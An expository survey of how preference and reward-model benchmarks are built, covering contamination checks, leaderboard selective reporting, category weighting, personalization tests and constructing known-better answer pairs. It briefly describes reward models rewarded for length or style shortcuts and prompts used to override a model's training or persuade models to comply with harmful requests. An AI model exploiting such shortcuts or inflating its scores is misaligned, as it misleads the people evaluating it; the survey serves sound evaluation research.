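BenchBuilder's filter almost guaranteed that Arena-Hard would be technical. A prompt must have at least six of the seven qualities to pass. A request for a wedding speech would probably lack both problem-solving and technical accuracy, so it would fail even if a good speech is hard to write. Lin and colleagues found that over 57% of the original Arena-Hard was coding and debugging, compared with 6% coding in AlpacaEval. In 2025, programming made up only about 4% of ChatGPT messages, while practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80%.

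This is a particular problem when comparing alignment methods, because a debugging question mostly tests whether the code works, not the tone or caution that preference training is meant to shape. A method that makes a model much better at giving advice might barely raise its score on Arena-Hard.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven qualities may favour technical subjects. The case for filtering is that easy prompts reveal little about which model is better. If both models name the right president, the judge can only compare their style. Lin and colleagues built WildBench from WildChat to keep the difficulty without the skew. Three language models rated the difficulty of each prompt, and the researchers dropped only those that all three rated easy or very easy. They then sampled 1,500 prompts in roughly the original mix of categories, and human reviewers helped cut these to 1,024.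 *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) instead samples nearly equal numbers from each category. This ensures that small subjects such as law and medicine are well represented, but the resulting mix doesn't match what any real group of users asks.

WildBench's approach better supports claims about users, though only about their harder requests. It matches the mix of subjects in the logs but leaves out the easy requests within each subject. A benchmark can cover both easy and hard requests by adding a random sample of logged prompts and reporting its results separately. If two methods differ on the hard prompts but tie on the random sample, users would rarely notice the difference.

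### Checking for overlap with the training data

Contamination is overlap between the test material and the training data of the tested model, the reward model or the judge. It affects some widely used data sets. Lambert reports that UltraFeedback, the preference data in several of the experiments above, overlaps with TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. WildChat overlaps with safety tests. Two methods trained on UltraFeedback may both gain on TruthfulQA, but one may memorise more than the other, so the overlap can still bias a comparison between them.

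*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Its researchers fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks, 1,245 questions in all. The contaminated model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the clean one. This is an extreme case, and the training data included the answers. Chat prompts have no single right answer to memorise, so the gain from seeing them is probably smaller.

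The simplest check is to look for identical prompts, usually after tidying the text. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) converts prompts to lower case and standardises characters and spaces. It removed 2,245 (9%) of the 24,806 preference pairs in its final test set because of overlapping prompts.

A looser check looks for shared sequences of words. Lambert's examples came from matching any eight consecutive words. A third check converts the prompts into embeddings and finds each test prompt's nearest neighbour in the training data. For a test prompt about removing wine stains, that neighbour might be "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?"

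| Test prompt | Identical after tidying | Shares eight words in a row | Close in embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question without the question mark | No, unless tidying removes punctuation | Yes | Yes |
| "How do I get red wine out of a silk shirt?" | No | Yes | Probably |
| "What removes a claret stain from a woollen sweater?" | No | No | Probably |

Word matching flags the silk shirt prompt, which may need different advice, and misses the claret prompt, which is the same question. Comparing embeddings catches the claret prompt but requires a similarity threshold. A threshold chosen for one embedding model may not suit another, so a person still needs to read the close matches. Lin and colleagues set their threshold at 0.9 after inspecting examples by hand.

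All three checks require access to the training data, which most developers don't publish. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes an alternative, which is to show the model most of a test question and see whether it can complete the rest word for word. Success is good evidence of contamination, but failure doesn't rule it out. In that work, some of Alibaba's Qwen models could complete questions from older mathematics tests but not from the newest one. Designers can also choose benchmarks by release date. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses only benchmarks released no more than a month before its base model. This works only if the prompts are also new, since a recent benchmark may reuse old ones.

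Overlap can also come from the source of the labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) notes that GPT-4 labelled the better answer for some of RewardBench's harder chat prompts. This favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences, even if the prompts were not in their training data.

### An overlap check on 150 new prompts

In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) checked a small test set in unusual detail. Three teams of scholars wrote training data to align a model with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions, choosing prompts that existing models answered badly. Each team's leader then wrote 50 new test prompts without looking for such failures.

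None of the 150 test prompts appeared word for word in the training data, but a manual review found six close rephrasings. A model fine-tuned on the new example answers won 231 of 450 judgements (51.3%) against the baseline model. Three people judged each prompt, so the six rephrasings account for 18 judgements. Even if the fine-tuned model won all 18, removing them would lower its win rate by only about two percentage points, to 49.3% (213 of 432).

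For the embedding check, Sencar and colleagues measured the similarity between a test prompt $x$ and a training prompt $t$ as

$$s(x,t) = \frac{(e_x - \mu)\cdot(e_t - \mu)}{\lVert e_x - \mu\rVert\,\lVert e_t - \mu\rVert},$$

where $e_x$ and $e_t$ are the two embeddings and $\mu$ is the average embedding of the training prompts. Without subtracting $\mu$, even unrelated prompts looked similar. With it, random pairs of training prompts scored about 0 and identical prompts would score 1.

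The median similarity between a test prompt and its nearest training prompt was 0.45. As a baseline, the researchers also compared each training prompt with its nearest neighbour among the other training prompts, which gave a median of 0.50. The test prompts were therefore mostly new questions on familiar topics. One team's baseline was 0.72 because the team had phrased the same questions in several ways. Such repetition raises the baseline and could hide contamination in the test set.

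Who wrote the prompts mattered far more than the six rephrasings, so a test written by one team would have given very different results. The fine-tuned model beat the baseline by 80.0% to 6.7% on the first team's prompts, but only by 33.3% to 20.7% on the second team's. Both sets were about equally close to the training data, so distance doesn't explain the difference. Adding DPO on the scholars' preference pairs gave a further lead of 0.7 points on the first team's prompts and about 13 points on the third team's. With 50 prompts per team, these differences are uncertain, and the overall lead from the preference pairs was not statistically significant.

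### What near and far prompts measure

A test prompt copied from the training data mainly measures memory, while a new question on a familiar topic measures whether the model learned what the preference data was meant to teach it. Prompts far from the training data measure whether that learning carries over to other topics and whether training damaged the model's other abilities. Sencar and colleagues used their 150 prompts for the familiar topics and standard tests for the rest. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, the baseline scored 56.3%, and the two models trained on the new data scored 56.0% and 56.1%.

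Two methods can rank differently on near and far prompts. Suppose method A wins 70% of comparisons on near prompts and 52% on far ones, while method B wins 62% and 58%. If 80% of the test prompts are near, A leads 66.4% to 61.2% overall. If 80% are far, B leads 58.8% to 55.6%. Reporting near and far results separately shows this difference, which a single average would hide.

Training on the same kind of prompts as the test can raise a model's score a lot, even without copying the test prompts. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, drawing 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data from Chatbot Arena. The models' win rates on Arena-Hard against Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. MMLU scores did not improve, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena. But MMLU doesn't test conversation, so the models may have become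 better at chat in general. Testing them on chat prompts from another source would help settle this.

### Private testing and selective reporting on leaderboards

Live leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena collect new prompts every day, which should make contamination harder, but many of those prompts are repeats. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that removing duplicates eliminated about 8.6% of votes. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. A developer that receives one month's prompts therefore has an advantage the next month.

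A leaderboard with clean prompts can still mislead if developers test many models and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena leading up to Llama 4's release in 2025. To see how much luck could affect a score, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

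The site's operators replied that the error margins, about 21 points either way, overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score tends to overstate the model's rating. If those are 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average. More votes shrink the effect. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it fades as new votes arrive.

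Singh and colleagues' simulations gave larger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, with about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that the assumed spread between variants was arbitrary. Some of the gain from choosing among different variants also reflects real differences in quality.

That improvement helps users only if the developer releases the winning variant. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025).

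Under its April 2026 policy, Arena, as the site is now called, still lets developers test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. It marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which addresses the noise. Singh and colleagues had recommended requiring developers to publish the scores of rejected variants, but Arena does not require this. It also shares conversation data from these tests with the developers, who can use the prompts for training.

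The designer of a fixed benchmark can guard against researchers selecting models by their final test scores by splitting the prompts into two sets. Researchers can use the first set as often as they like to choose a model for each method, then test the chosen models once on the second set.

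## Sorting prompts into categories and weighting them

Models trained with two different alignment methods can get the same average score even when one writes better code and the other gives better advice. Benchmark designers therefore sort the test prompts into categories and report a score for each. Most also combine the category scores into one number, and the weights they choose can determine which method ranks first.

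### What separate scores reveal

Designers most often sort prompts by task, such as coding, mathematics or creative writing. Sorting by difficulty shows whether a model's lead comes only from easy requests. Harmful requests need their own category because refusing is often the right response to them but not to other requests. In a combined score, a model that refuses everything could offset its losses on other requests with its gains on harmful ones. Designers also sort prompts by language and type of user.

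In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted the prompts behind 135,634 Chatbot Arena votes from 2025 into 53 topics and ranked the models within each. The rank correlation with the overall ranking was above 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing. Three Claude models ranked in the top five for data processing, although none of them made the overall top 20. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30. Some of the variation is probably noise, since small topics have few votes.

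*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) relabelled the items of 54 existing benchmarks and found similar reversals. Among 15 open models, 29.5% of pairs swap places between science and the category for art and sports. The paper also shows how splitting results by language can mislead. The English version of MMLU leans towards the humanities and social sciences, while 76.1% of its Korean counterpart covers science, technology and mathematics. A model that scores lower on the Korean test may be weak in Korean or weak in science. Telling which requires tests with the same mix of subjects in both languages.

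### Who assigns the labels

Simple rules are enough to assign some labels. Chatbot Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* describes a coding category, identified by code blocks and the names of programming languages, and a category for prompts longer than 500 tokens. Rules take little compute and give the same result every time, but a keyword rule could label a question about pet pythons as coding.

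Keywords don't reliably identify creative writing prompts, so a language model checks each prompt for qualities such as originality and emotional expression. A request for a sarcastic thank-you email counts as creative writing, but a request for an ordinary one does not. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used a topic classifier and then inspected the prompts by hand.

Jung and colleagues derived their topics from the data. One language model described each prompt in a few words, an algorithm grouped similar descriptions into 400 clusters, and a stronger model arranged the clusters under broader headings. The researchers then corrected the results, adding 10% of the broader headings themselves and moving 13% of the clusters.

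### Wrong labels and overlapping categories

A labeller can have high accuracy and still put many wrong prompts in a small category. Chatbot Arena's creative-writing labeller agreed with a second language model on 96.1% of prompts. It found 96.6% of the creative ones, but only 66.7% of the prompts it selected were creative. These figures imply that about 75 prompts in 1,000 are creative, and that the labeller finds 73 of them and wrongly adds 36 others. If a model wins 60% of comparisons on creative prompts and 50% on the rest, its score in this category would be about 57%, because the score includes the wrongly added prompts.

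Chatbot Arena's mathematics category is supposed to contain clear, objective problems. When Jung and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check 8,035 prompts with that label, it found a definite answer for only 2,773. A benchmark can grade those by correctness, but the others need a judge's opinion, so a single mathematics score combines correctness with opinion.

A benchmark's name is an even rougher label. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* found that 65.1% of English items fall outside their benchmark's advertised subjects. The model that assigned the subjects was right on 87.1% of validation items, so labelling errors could explain perhaps 13 of those 65.1 points.

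Researchers can also mix up category scores when they write up the results. In one of RewardBench 2's appendix tables, a reward model scores 74.3% on factuality and 35.6% on instruction following. In another, the same two scores appear under "chat" and "factuality". The overall average is 63.5 in both tables, so comparing the averages would not reveal the mix-up.

Categories can overlap without harm if their results are reported separately. On Chatbot Arena, one prompt can belong to several categories, and LMArena's *Re-introducing Vision Arena Categories* notes that a message may belong to none. Averaging the category scores therefore counts some prompts several times and others not at all. A difficult programming problem with calculations could count under coding, mathematics and hard prompts, while a request for a poem counts once, under creative writing. Chatbot Arena found that the rankings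 for those three technical categories resemble each other more than they resemble the creative-writing ranking, so an equal average of all four would give three-quarters of the weight to closely related abilities. One remedy is to divide a prompt's weight among its labels, so that a prompt with three labels counts as a third of a prompt in each category.

### Equal categories or equal items

RewardBench 2 has six categories of very different sizes: factuality, mathematics, safety, precise instructions (such as "answer without the letter u"), focus (whether an answer addresses the question) and ties (questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow). The table compares Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model used as a judge, with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a small specialised reward model.

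| Category | Items | Share of items | Gemini | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 25.5% | 75.5 | 79.9 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | 8.6% | 61.9 | 50.0 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 9.8% | 89.8 | 77.0 |
| Safety | 450 | 24.1% | 88.1 | 94.0 |
| Focus | 495 | 26.5% | 80.5 | 96.4 |
| Ties | 102 | 5.5% | 81.1 | 72.9 |
| **Equal categories** | | | **79.5** | **78.4** |
| **Equal items** | | | **80.4** | **84.4** |

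RewardBench 2's official score is the plain average of the six categories:

$$\text{Gemini: } \frac{75.5+61.9+89.8+88.1+80.5+81.1}{6}=79.5 \qquad \text{Skywork: } \frac{79.9+50.0+77.0+94.0+96.4+72.9}{6}=78.4$$

To count every item equally, multiply each score by the number of items in its category, add up the results and divide by the total of 1,865 items:

$$\text{Gemini: } \frac{475(75.5)+160(61.9)+183(89.8)+450(88.1)+495(80.5)+102(81.1)}{1865}=\frac{149{,}964.6}{1865}=80.4$$

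$$\text{Skywork: } \frac{475(79.9)+160(50.0)+183(77.0)+450(94.0)+495(96.4)+102(72.9)}{1865}=\frac{157{,}497.3}{1865}=84.4$$

This treats the ties score as an accuracy, although it also depends on how far apart the reward model scores right and wrong answers. The reversal remains when ties are left out, at 80.4 to 85.1, so this simplification doesn't cause it.

The order changes because Gemini leads in the three small categories and Skywork in the three large ones. The small categories contain 24% of the items but receive half the weight when categories count equally. One item in the ties category then counts nearly as much as five in the focus category. When items count equally, Skywork's lead comes almost entirely from the focus category. Without it, the item-weighted scores would be 80.4 for Gemini and 80.1 for Skywork.

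### Which weighting suits which purpose

Weighting every prompt equally makes sense when the prompts are a random sample of what users ask. The score then estimates how often a model does well in practice, and common requests rightly count for more. RewardBench 2 isn't such a sample, because its category sizes depend on how many suitable prompts the researchers found and how many passed their checks. Weighting its categories equally is easier to defend, as long as the reader accepts that handling ties matters as much as getting facts right.

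A developer building a particular product can do better than either. For a mathematics tutor, the weights might be 60% mathematics, 20% factuality and 20% precise instructions, and Gemini would lead Skywork by 81.4 to 72.2. For a customer-service assistant, the weights might be half safety and half focus, and Skywork would lead by 95.2 to 84.3. Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets users set such weights for Chatbot Arena topics. It also shows example prompts, which is sensible because the topic labels can fit loosely.

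Some requirements should be kept out of the average. If a product must refuse dangerous requests, a minimum safety score protects users better than a large weight on safety, because with a weight a model could still offset a low safety score with a high mathematics score.

Weights often have little effect on rankings. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark of 40 genomic models, produces almost the same ranking whether its 13 categories or its 100 tasks count equally, with a rank correlation of 0.988. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on investment-banking work, the top model stays first even when one grading category counts triple. Weights can reverse the order of two models only if each scores higher in at least one category, and a much stronger model usually scores higher in nearly all of them. Alignment methods applied to the same starting model rarely differ that much, so weights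 can more easily change their order. In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, for example, PPO beat DPO by 2.9 points in coding but trailed it by 2.5 points in truthfulness. DPO would lead in a weighted average of those two scores if truthfulness received more than 54% of the weight.

### What small categories cost

For a category with $n$ items and accuracy $p$, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the score, is

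$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad\text{for example}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{160}} = 0.039.$$

A reward model that scores 40% on the 160 precise-instruction items has a standard error of 3.9 points, so its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 32% to 48%. Halving the standard error would take 640 items.

Equal category weights add more of this noise to the overall score. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between Gemini and Skywork is about 1.6 points with equal categories and 1.2 with equal items. Gemini's lead of 1.1 points could therefore be chance, while Skywork's lead of 4.0 probably isn't. Both models were tested on the same items, so the true standard errors may be somewhat smaller.

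The number of prompts in a category need not be proportional to its weight. A designer can collect 400 prompts for every category, so that each score is reasonably precise, and then weight each category by how often users make that kind of request.

### Learning the weights from preferences

A designer can fit weights to an existing ranking instead of choosing them. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) did this for individual questions in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, using the results of 4,364 models on 21,065 questions from five standard tests. To get a target ranking, they used reward models to score the same models' answers to a sixth test.

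Their method gives each question a weight and each model $i$ a total $s_i$, the weighted sum of its results. It then looks for the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{i \succ j} \log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big),$$

where the sum covers every pair in which the target ranking places model $i$ above model $j$. This is the loss used to train reward models, applied to whole models instead of single answers. The weights need not be positive, so a correct answer can lower a model's total. They show which questions predict the target ranking, not which questions matter.

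Gutierrez and colleagues learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on models with at least 70 billion parameters. The table shows the results for two reward models trained to judge helpfulness.

| Scoring | ArmoRM: rank correlation | ArmoRM: pairs in the right order | GPT2: rank correlation | GPT2: pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions equal | 0.154 | 54.2% | 0.044 | 48.0% |
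| Best single task | 0.492 | 67.5% | 0.306 | 62.1% |
| Learned weights | 0.707 | 77.8% | 0.333 | 62.0% |

Learned weights help a great deal when ArmoRM is the target, but with the GPT2 reward model they do no better than picking the one task that best matches the target. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that the original questions must already correlate with the target for the method to work well.

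The method also needs a lot of data, about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, whereas a comparison of alignment methods might produce a few dozen trained models. Some groups of about 20 models worked nearly as well, but the researchers could identify them only afterwards. The targets came from reward models, not people, so the weights may reproduce their biases. Gutierrez and colleagues also acknowledge that anyone who already has a trustworthy ranking has less need of a benchmark. The approach makes most sense when human judgements exist for many older models but would cost too much to collect for each new one.

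### Splitting by person

People can disagree about the best answer to the same prompt. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, give the example of a question about genetic editing, where one user wants clinical data and another wants a simple comparison with an eraser. They describe ordinary alignment as learning the average over users,

$$\pi_s(y \mid c) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\pi_p(y \mid u, c)\big],$$

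where $\pi_p$ is how strongly user $u$ favours answer $y$ in context $c$, and $\pi_s$ is the average of this over all users.

Win rates broken down by topic don't show how preferences differ between users. A 60% win rate can mean that every user prefers the model's answers 60% of the time, or that 60% of users always prefer them and the other 40% never do. If everyone asks about the same topics, the win rate is 60% in every topic in both cases. Telling the two cases apart requires a separate score for each user.

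*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind with 1,586 fictional users, based on US census records and given invented values and habits. For each user and prompt, GPT-4 wrote a general answer and then rewrote it to suit the user. The rewritten answer counts as the chosen one.

The researchers divided 3,868 prompts into a training pool of 3,000 and a held-out set of 868. Each user has 100 training pairs and 50 test pairs on different prompts from the pool, plus 50 test pairs on held-out prompts. Across all users, each prompt in the pool appears in about 53 training pairs. A "seen" test prompt is therefore one that the model was trained on with other users' preferences, but not with this user's.

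| Test user | Prompt from the training pool | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Can the method separate this user's taste from other people's? | Does it apply that taste to a new question? |
| New | Can it suit a stranger on a familiar question? | Can it suit a stranger on a new question? |

PERSONA's pairs for each user fill the top row. Castricato and colleagues also mention 1,000 training users and 568 test users, which would fill the bottom row but don't add up to 1,586. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) tests both known and new personas, using new comparisons for the known ones. Testing on new users measures personalisation only if the method receives some information about them, such as a description or a few past choices. Without that information, the method can only offer what most people like.

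PERSONA also pairs users and prompts at random, which removes the link between what people ask and what they prefer. Comparing groups across data sets brings that link back, because the data sets cover different topics. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Anthropic's HH-RLHF consists mostly of factual material, while Community Alignment, a newer multinational data set, has more about morals, relationships and self-image. A difference in preferences between their annotators could therefore reflect the topics they discussed rather than the people themselves.

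### Real users and simulated ones

Castricato and colleagues checked their fictional users by asking 80 people to play 20 of them. GPT-4's choices agreed well with the players' choices. But the players were also guessing what an invented person would want, so the check provides little evidence about whether GPT-4 can predict real individuals' preferences.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *PRISM-X*. They started with PRISM, a 2023 data set of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries, which also supplied PERSONA's prompts. They used DPO to train one version of Llama 3.1 8B on everyone's preferences, and another that also learned a short code for each person. Two years later, 530 of the participants talked to both models without knowing which was which. They also talked to the original model and to one that received a description of the user in its prompt.

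On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the original and the individually tuned one 5.8 points above it. Most of the gain therefore came from preference training in general, and only about 1.5 points from tailoring it to the individual. The experiment tested known participants on new prompts and on emotional wellbeing, a topic that PRISM hadn't covered. Both models kept their advantage on that topic.

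Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant. When it ranked the models after reading the participant's own conversations, its overall results correlated at 0.99 with the participants', but it put the pooled model ahead of the individually tuned one. It picked the participant's favourite of the four models only 40% of the time after reading those conversations and 32% after holding its own, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100%. Simulated users can therefore help find large differences between methods, but they are a poor test of the small gains from personalisation.

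Few public data sets contain repeated judgements by identifiable real people. *EpiPersona* (2026) names PRISM and Arena as two of them. Community Alignment is larger, with over 200,000 comparisons by more than 3,000 annotators in five countries, according to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). The researchers kept the 2,387 annotators who gave at least 20 responses. *MixDPO* (2026) tests an alignment method on PRISM and Community Alignment, and breaks down the PRISM results by age, gender, education, employment and type of conversation.

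Scores for single people are very imprecise. With a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error is 6.9 points for 50 test pairs and 11 points for 20. Researchers therefore have to average over many people, which raises the weighting problem again. Suppose 80 people give 20 judgements each and 20 people give 120 each. The 20 busiest people receive 60% of the weight if every judgement counts equally, but only 20% if every person does.

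## Building test pairs with a known better answer

To test whether a reward model or judge picks the better of two answers, a designer needs pairs in which the better answer is already known. The four main ways to establish this are counting human votes, checking answers against a known result, planting an error in a good answer, and writing answers that meet or break a rubric.

### Votes, checks, planted errors and rubrics

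*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which contains one data set of votes and one of checked answers. The vote data set has 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes by 6,120 people on answers from 20 models. The better answer is the one the voter chose, and ties don't count towards accuracy.

The second data set takes questions from five existing tests whose answers a program can check, including tests of mathematics, code and following instructions such as word limits. A model answered each question 32 times and the program marked every answer. The researchers mostly kept questions on which between 10% and 90% of the answers were right, because a model that is right once in 32 attempts may have guessed. They then paired right answers with wrong ones by the same model. When a test pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's, a reward model can succeed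 by recognising the stronger model's answer, and pairing answers from the same model prevents this.

Benchmark designers can extend this kind of control to questions that no program can check by planting errors in answers. For the chat questions in *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then, after a prompt designed to override its training, a version with factual mistakes. Human annotators confirmed that the first was correct and that the second contained an error. In one example, the correct answer is that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer is that it illustrates quantum entanglement. One reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

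The PPE paper objects that artificial mistakes may not look like the ones models make naturally. Malik and colleagues found some support for this when they built the factuality questions in RewardBench 2. The questions were hardest for reward models when all the bad answers contained natural mistakes, so reward models seem to be better at spotting errors made on request.

A rubric is useful when the better answer depends on who is asking. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) started from questions that came with a rubric listing what each asker wanted. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer using the rubric and another that deliberately avoided meeting it. On a 5-point scale for meeting the asker's wishes, human checkers rated the good answers about 4.9 and the bad ones about 1.5.

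The bad answers also scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for general helpfulness, although Ma and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of answer differ only in how well they suit the asker. By default, the reward models didn't see the asker's profile, yet the best one still reached 75.9% in one subject area. It must have relied on qualities that most people like, so a high score here is weak evidence of sensitivity to personal taste. The best scorer was Gemini 3 Flash, which also wrote the answers.

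### How RewardBench 2 builds its six categories

RewardBench 2 combines all of these methods except counting votes. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased messages from WildChat users. Malik and colleagues began with about 3,000 prompts, compared them with twenty common tests to rule out overlap, and removed unsuitable ones by hand. Outside the ties category, every item has one good answer and three bad ones.

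| Category | Prompts | Good answer | Bad answers | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | WildChat | Accurate | Contain errors, some natural and some made on request | Two language models must agree |
| Precise instructions | WildChat, with an added constraint | Meets the constraint | Break the constraint | A program, then a person |
| Mathematics | WildChat | Matches the models' most common answer | Don't match it | A language model, then a person |
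| Safety | CoCoNot, a set of requests that models should not simply fulfil | Declines, at least in part | Comply | GPT-4o with a rubric, then a person |
| Focus | WildChat | Answers the prompt | Answer slightly different prompts | People check the method, not every item |
| Ties | Written by the researchers with AI help | Several right answers | Several wrong answers | A person |

For factuality, GPT-4o first sorts the answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picks the most accurate of the four, and the researchers discard the item if the two models disagree. This removed about 30% of items, probably including many with the subtlest errors, and it can't catch a mistake that both models miss. In one remaining item, the question is how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket, and a bad answer includes an invented bonus for hitting sixes deep in an otherwise sensible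 explanation.

A typical item for precise instructions is a request to explain the root meaning of "politics" and end every sentence with an emoji. All four answers come from the same model, because otherwise a reward model might have to choose between a poor answer that follows the rule and an excellent one that breaks it, with neither clearly better. For the same reason, the researchers dropped constraints that ruin the writing, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

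For mathematics, models in the pool answer each question five times, and the most common result becomes the provisional answer key. Llama 3.1 8B then compares each answer with the key. Differences in rounding and units make this comparison unreliable, so the researchers checked every item by hand. In one item, the three bad answers call a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80° obtuse when it is acute.

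Many current models refuse harmful requests, so the researchers had trouble finding bad answers for the safety category. They added models with weak safety training and used prompts that persuade other models to comply. They also left out parts of CoCoNot where people may disagree about what a model should do. One item asks for a guide to building a tattoo gun, and the good answer refuses. Since the good answer always declines at least in part, a reward model that favours every refusal would score very well in this category. To catch this bias, RM-Bench includes 157 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where refusing is the wrong answer.

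For the focus category, a language model slightly rewrites each prompt, and answers to the rewritten versions serve as the bad answers. One prompt asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the bad answers discuss the effects of its use on diplomacy, the environment and public opinion. This method takes little effort, but a rewritten prompt could occasionally produce an answer that also suits the original.

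The answers in RewardBench 2 come from 20 models, because a test with answers from only one model would give reward models built on that model an unfair advantage or disadvantage. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers by the language model they were built from.

### Guessing rates and the Ties category

Random guessing scores 25% on four-way items and 50% on pairs, so four-way items leave more room between a useless reward model and a perfect one. However, they also lower the scores of good models. Suppose a reward model ranks the good answer above any given bad one 90% of the time, and so scores 90% on pairs. To get a four-way item right, it has to rank the good answer above all three bad ones, which would happen 0.9³ = 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The true figure would probably be somewhat higher, because all three comparisons involve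 the same good answer. Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, and part of that drop comes from the format.

*RM-OPD* (2026) splits each four-way RewardBench 2 item into three pairs, which raises the accuracy of random guessing to 50%. Its scores are therefore not comparable with the official ones.

Malik and colleagues asked general language models to pick the best of four answers and, in a second test, to rate each answer separately from 1 to 10. They reported whichever score was higher. Separate ratings often tie, so a model that gives the good answer and one bad answer the same top rating gets half a point.

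The score for the ties category combines two conditions. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones:

$$\min_{\text{right}} r > \max_{\text{wrong}} r, \qquad \min_{\text{right}} r - \max_{\text{wrong}} r > \max_{\text{right}} r - \min_{\text{right}} r.$$

Here are the scores that three invented reward models give when the question asks for a colour of the rainbow, with brown as the wrong answer:

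| Reward model | Red | Green | Violet | Brown | Right above wrong? | Gap larger than spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes (1.5 against 0.5) |
| B | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Yes | No (1.0 against 4.0) |
| C | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | No | No |

Reward model B ranks the answers correctly but could still do harm in training. A language model would gain one point by switching from brown to violet and four more by switching from violet to red, so it would learn to say "red" every time.

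### Length and formatting as shortcuts

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that the longer answer is chosen in 56 to 63% of pairs in open preference data sets. A reward model trained on such data can learn to favour length, and a test with the same bias toward longer answers will not reveal this.

PPE includes a baseline that always picks the longer answer. It scores 59.8% on the votes, slightly ahead of the reward model Nemotron-4-340B-Reward at 59.3%. Starling-RM-34B scores higher than both, at 62.9%. But on the votes that the shorter answer won, Starling scores only 39.2%, while Nemotron scores 62.7%. Much of Starling's overall lead seems to come from favouring longer answers.

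RM-Bench exposes this shortcut by varying style separately from content. It starts with a right and a wrong answer, both detailed and formatted with headings or lists. GPT-4o removes the formatting to make a plain version of each and then summarises that to make a short one. Comparing each right version with each wrong version gives nine pairs:

| | Wrong: short | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed and formatted |
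|---|---|---|---|
| **Right: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right: detailed and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct answer has the more appealing style in the Easy pairs and the less appealing style in the Hard pairs. A reward model that scored responses only on style would get 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard, so its average would be no better than guessing.

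| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

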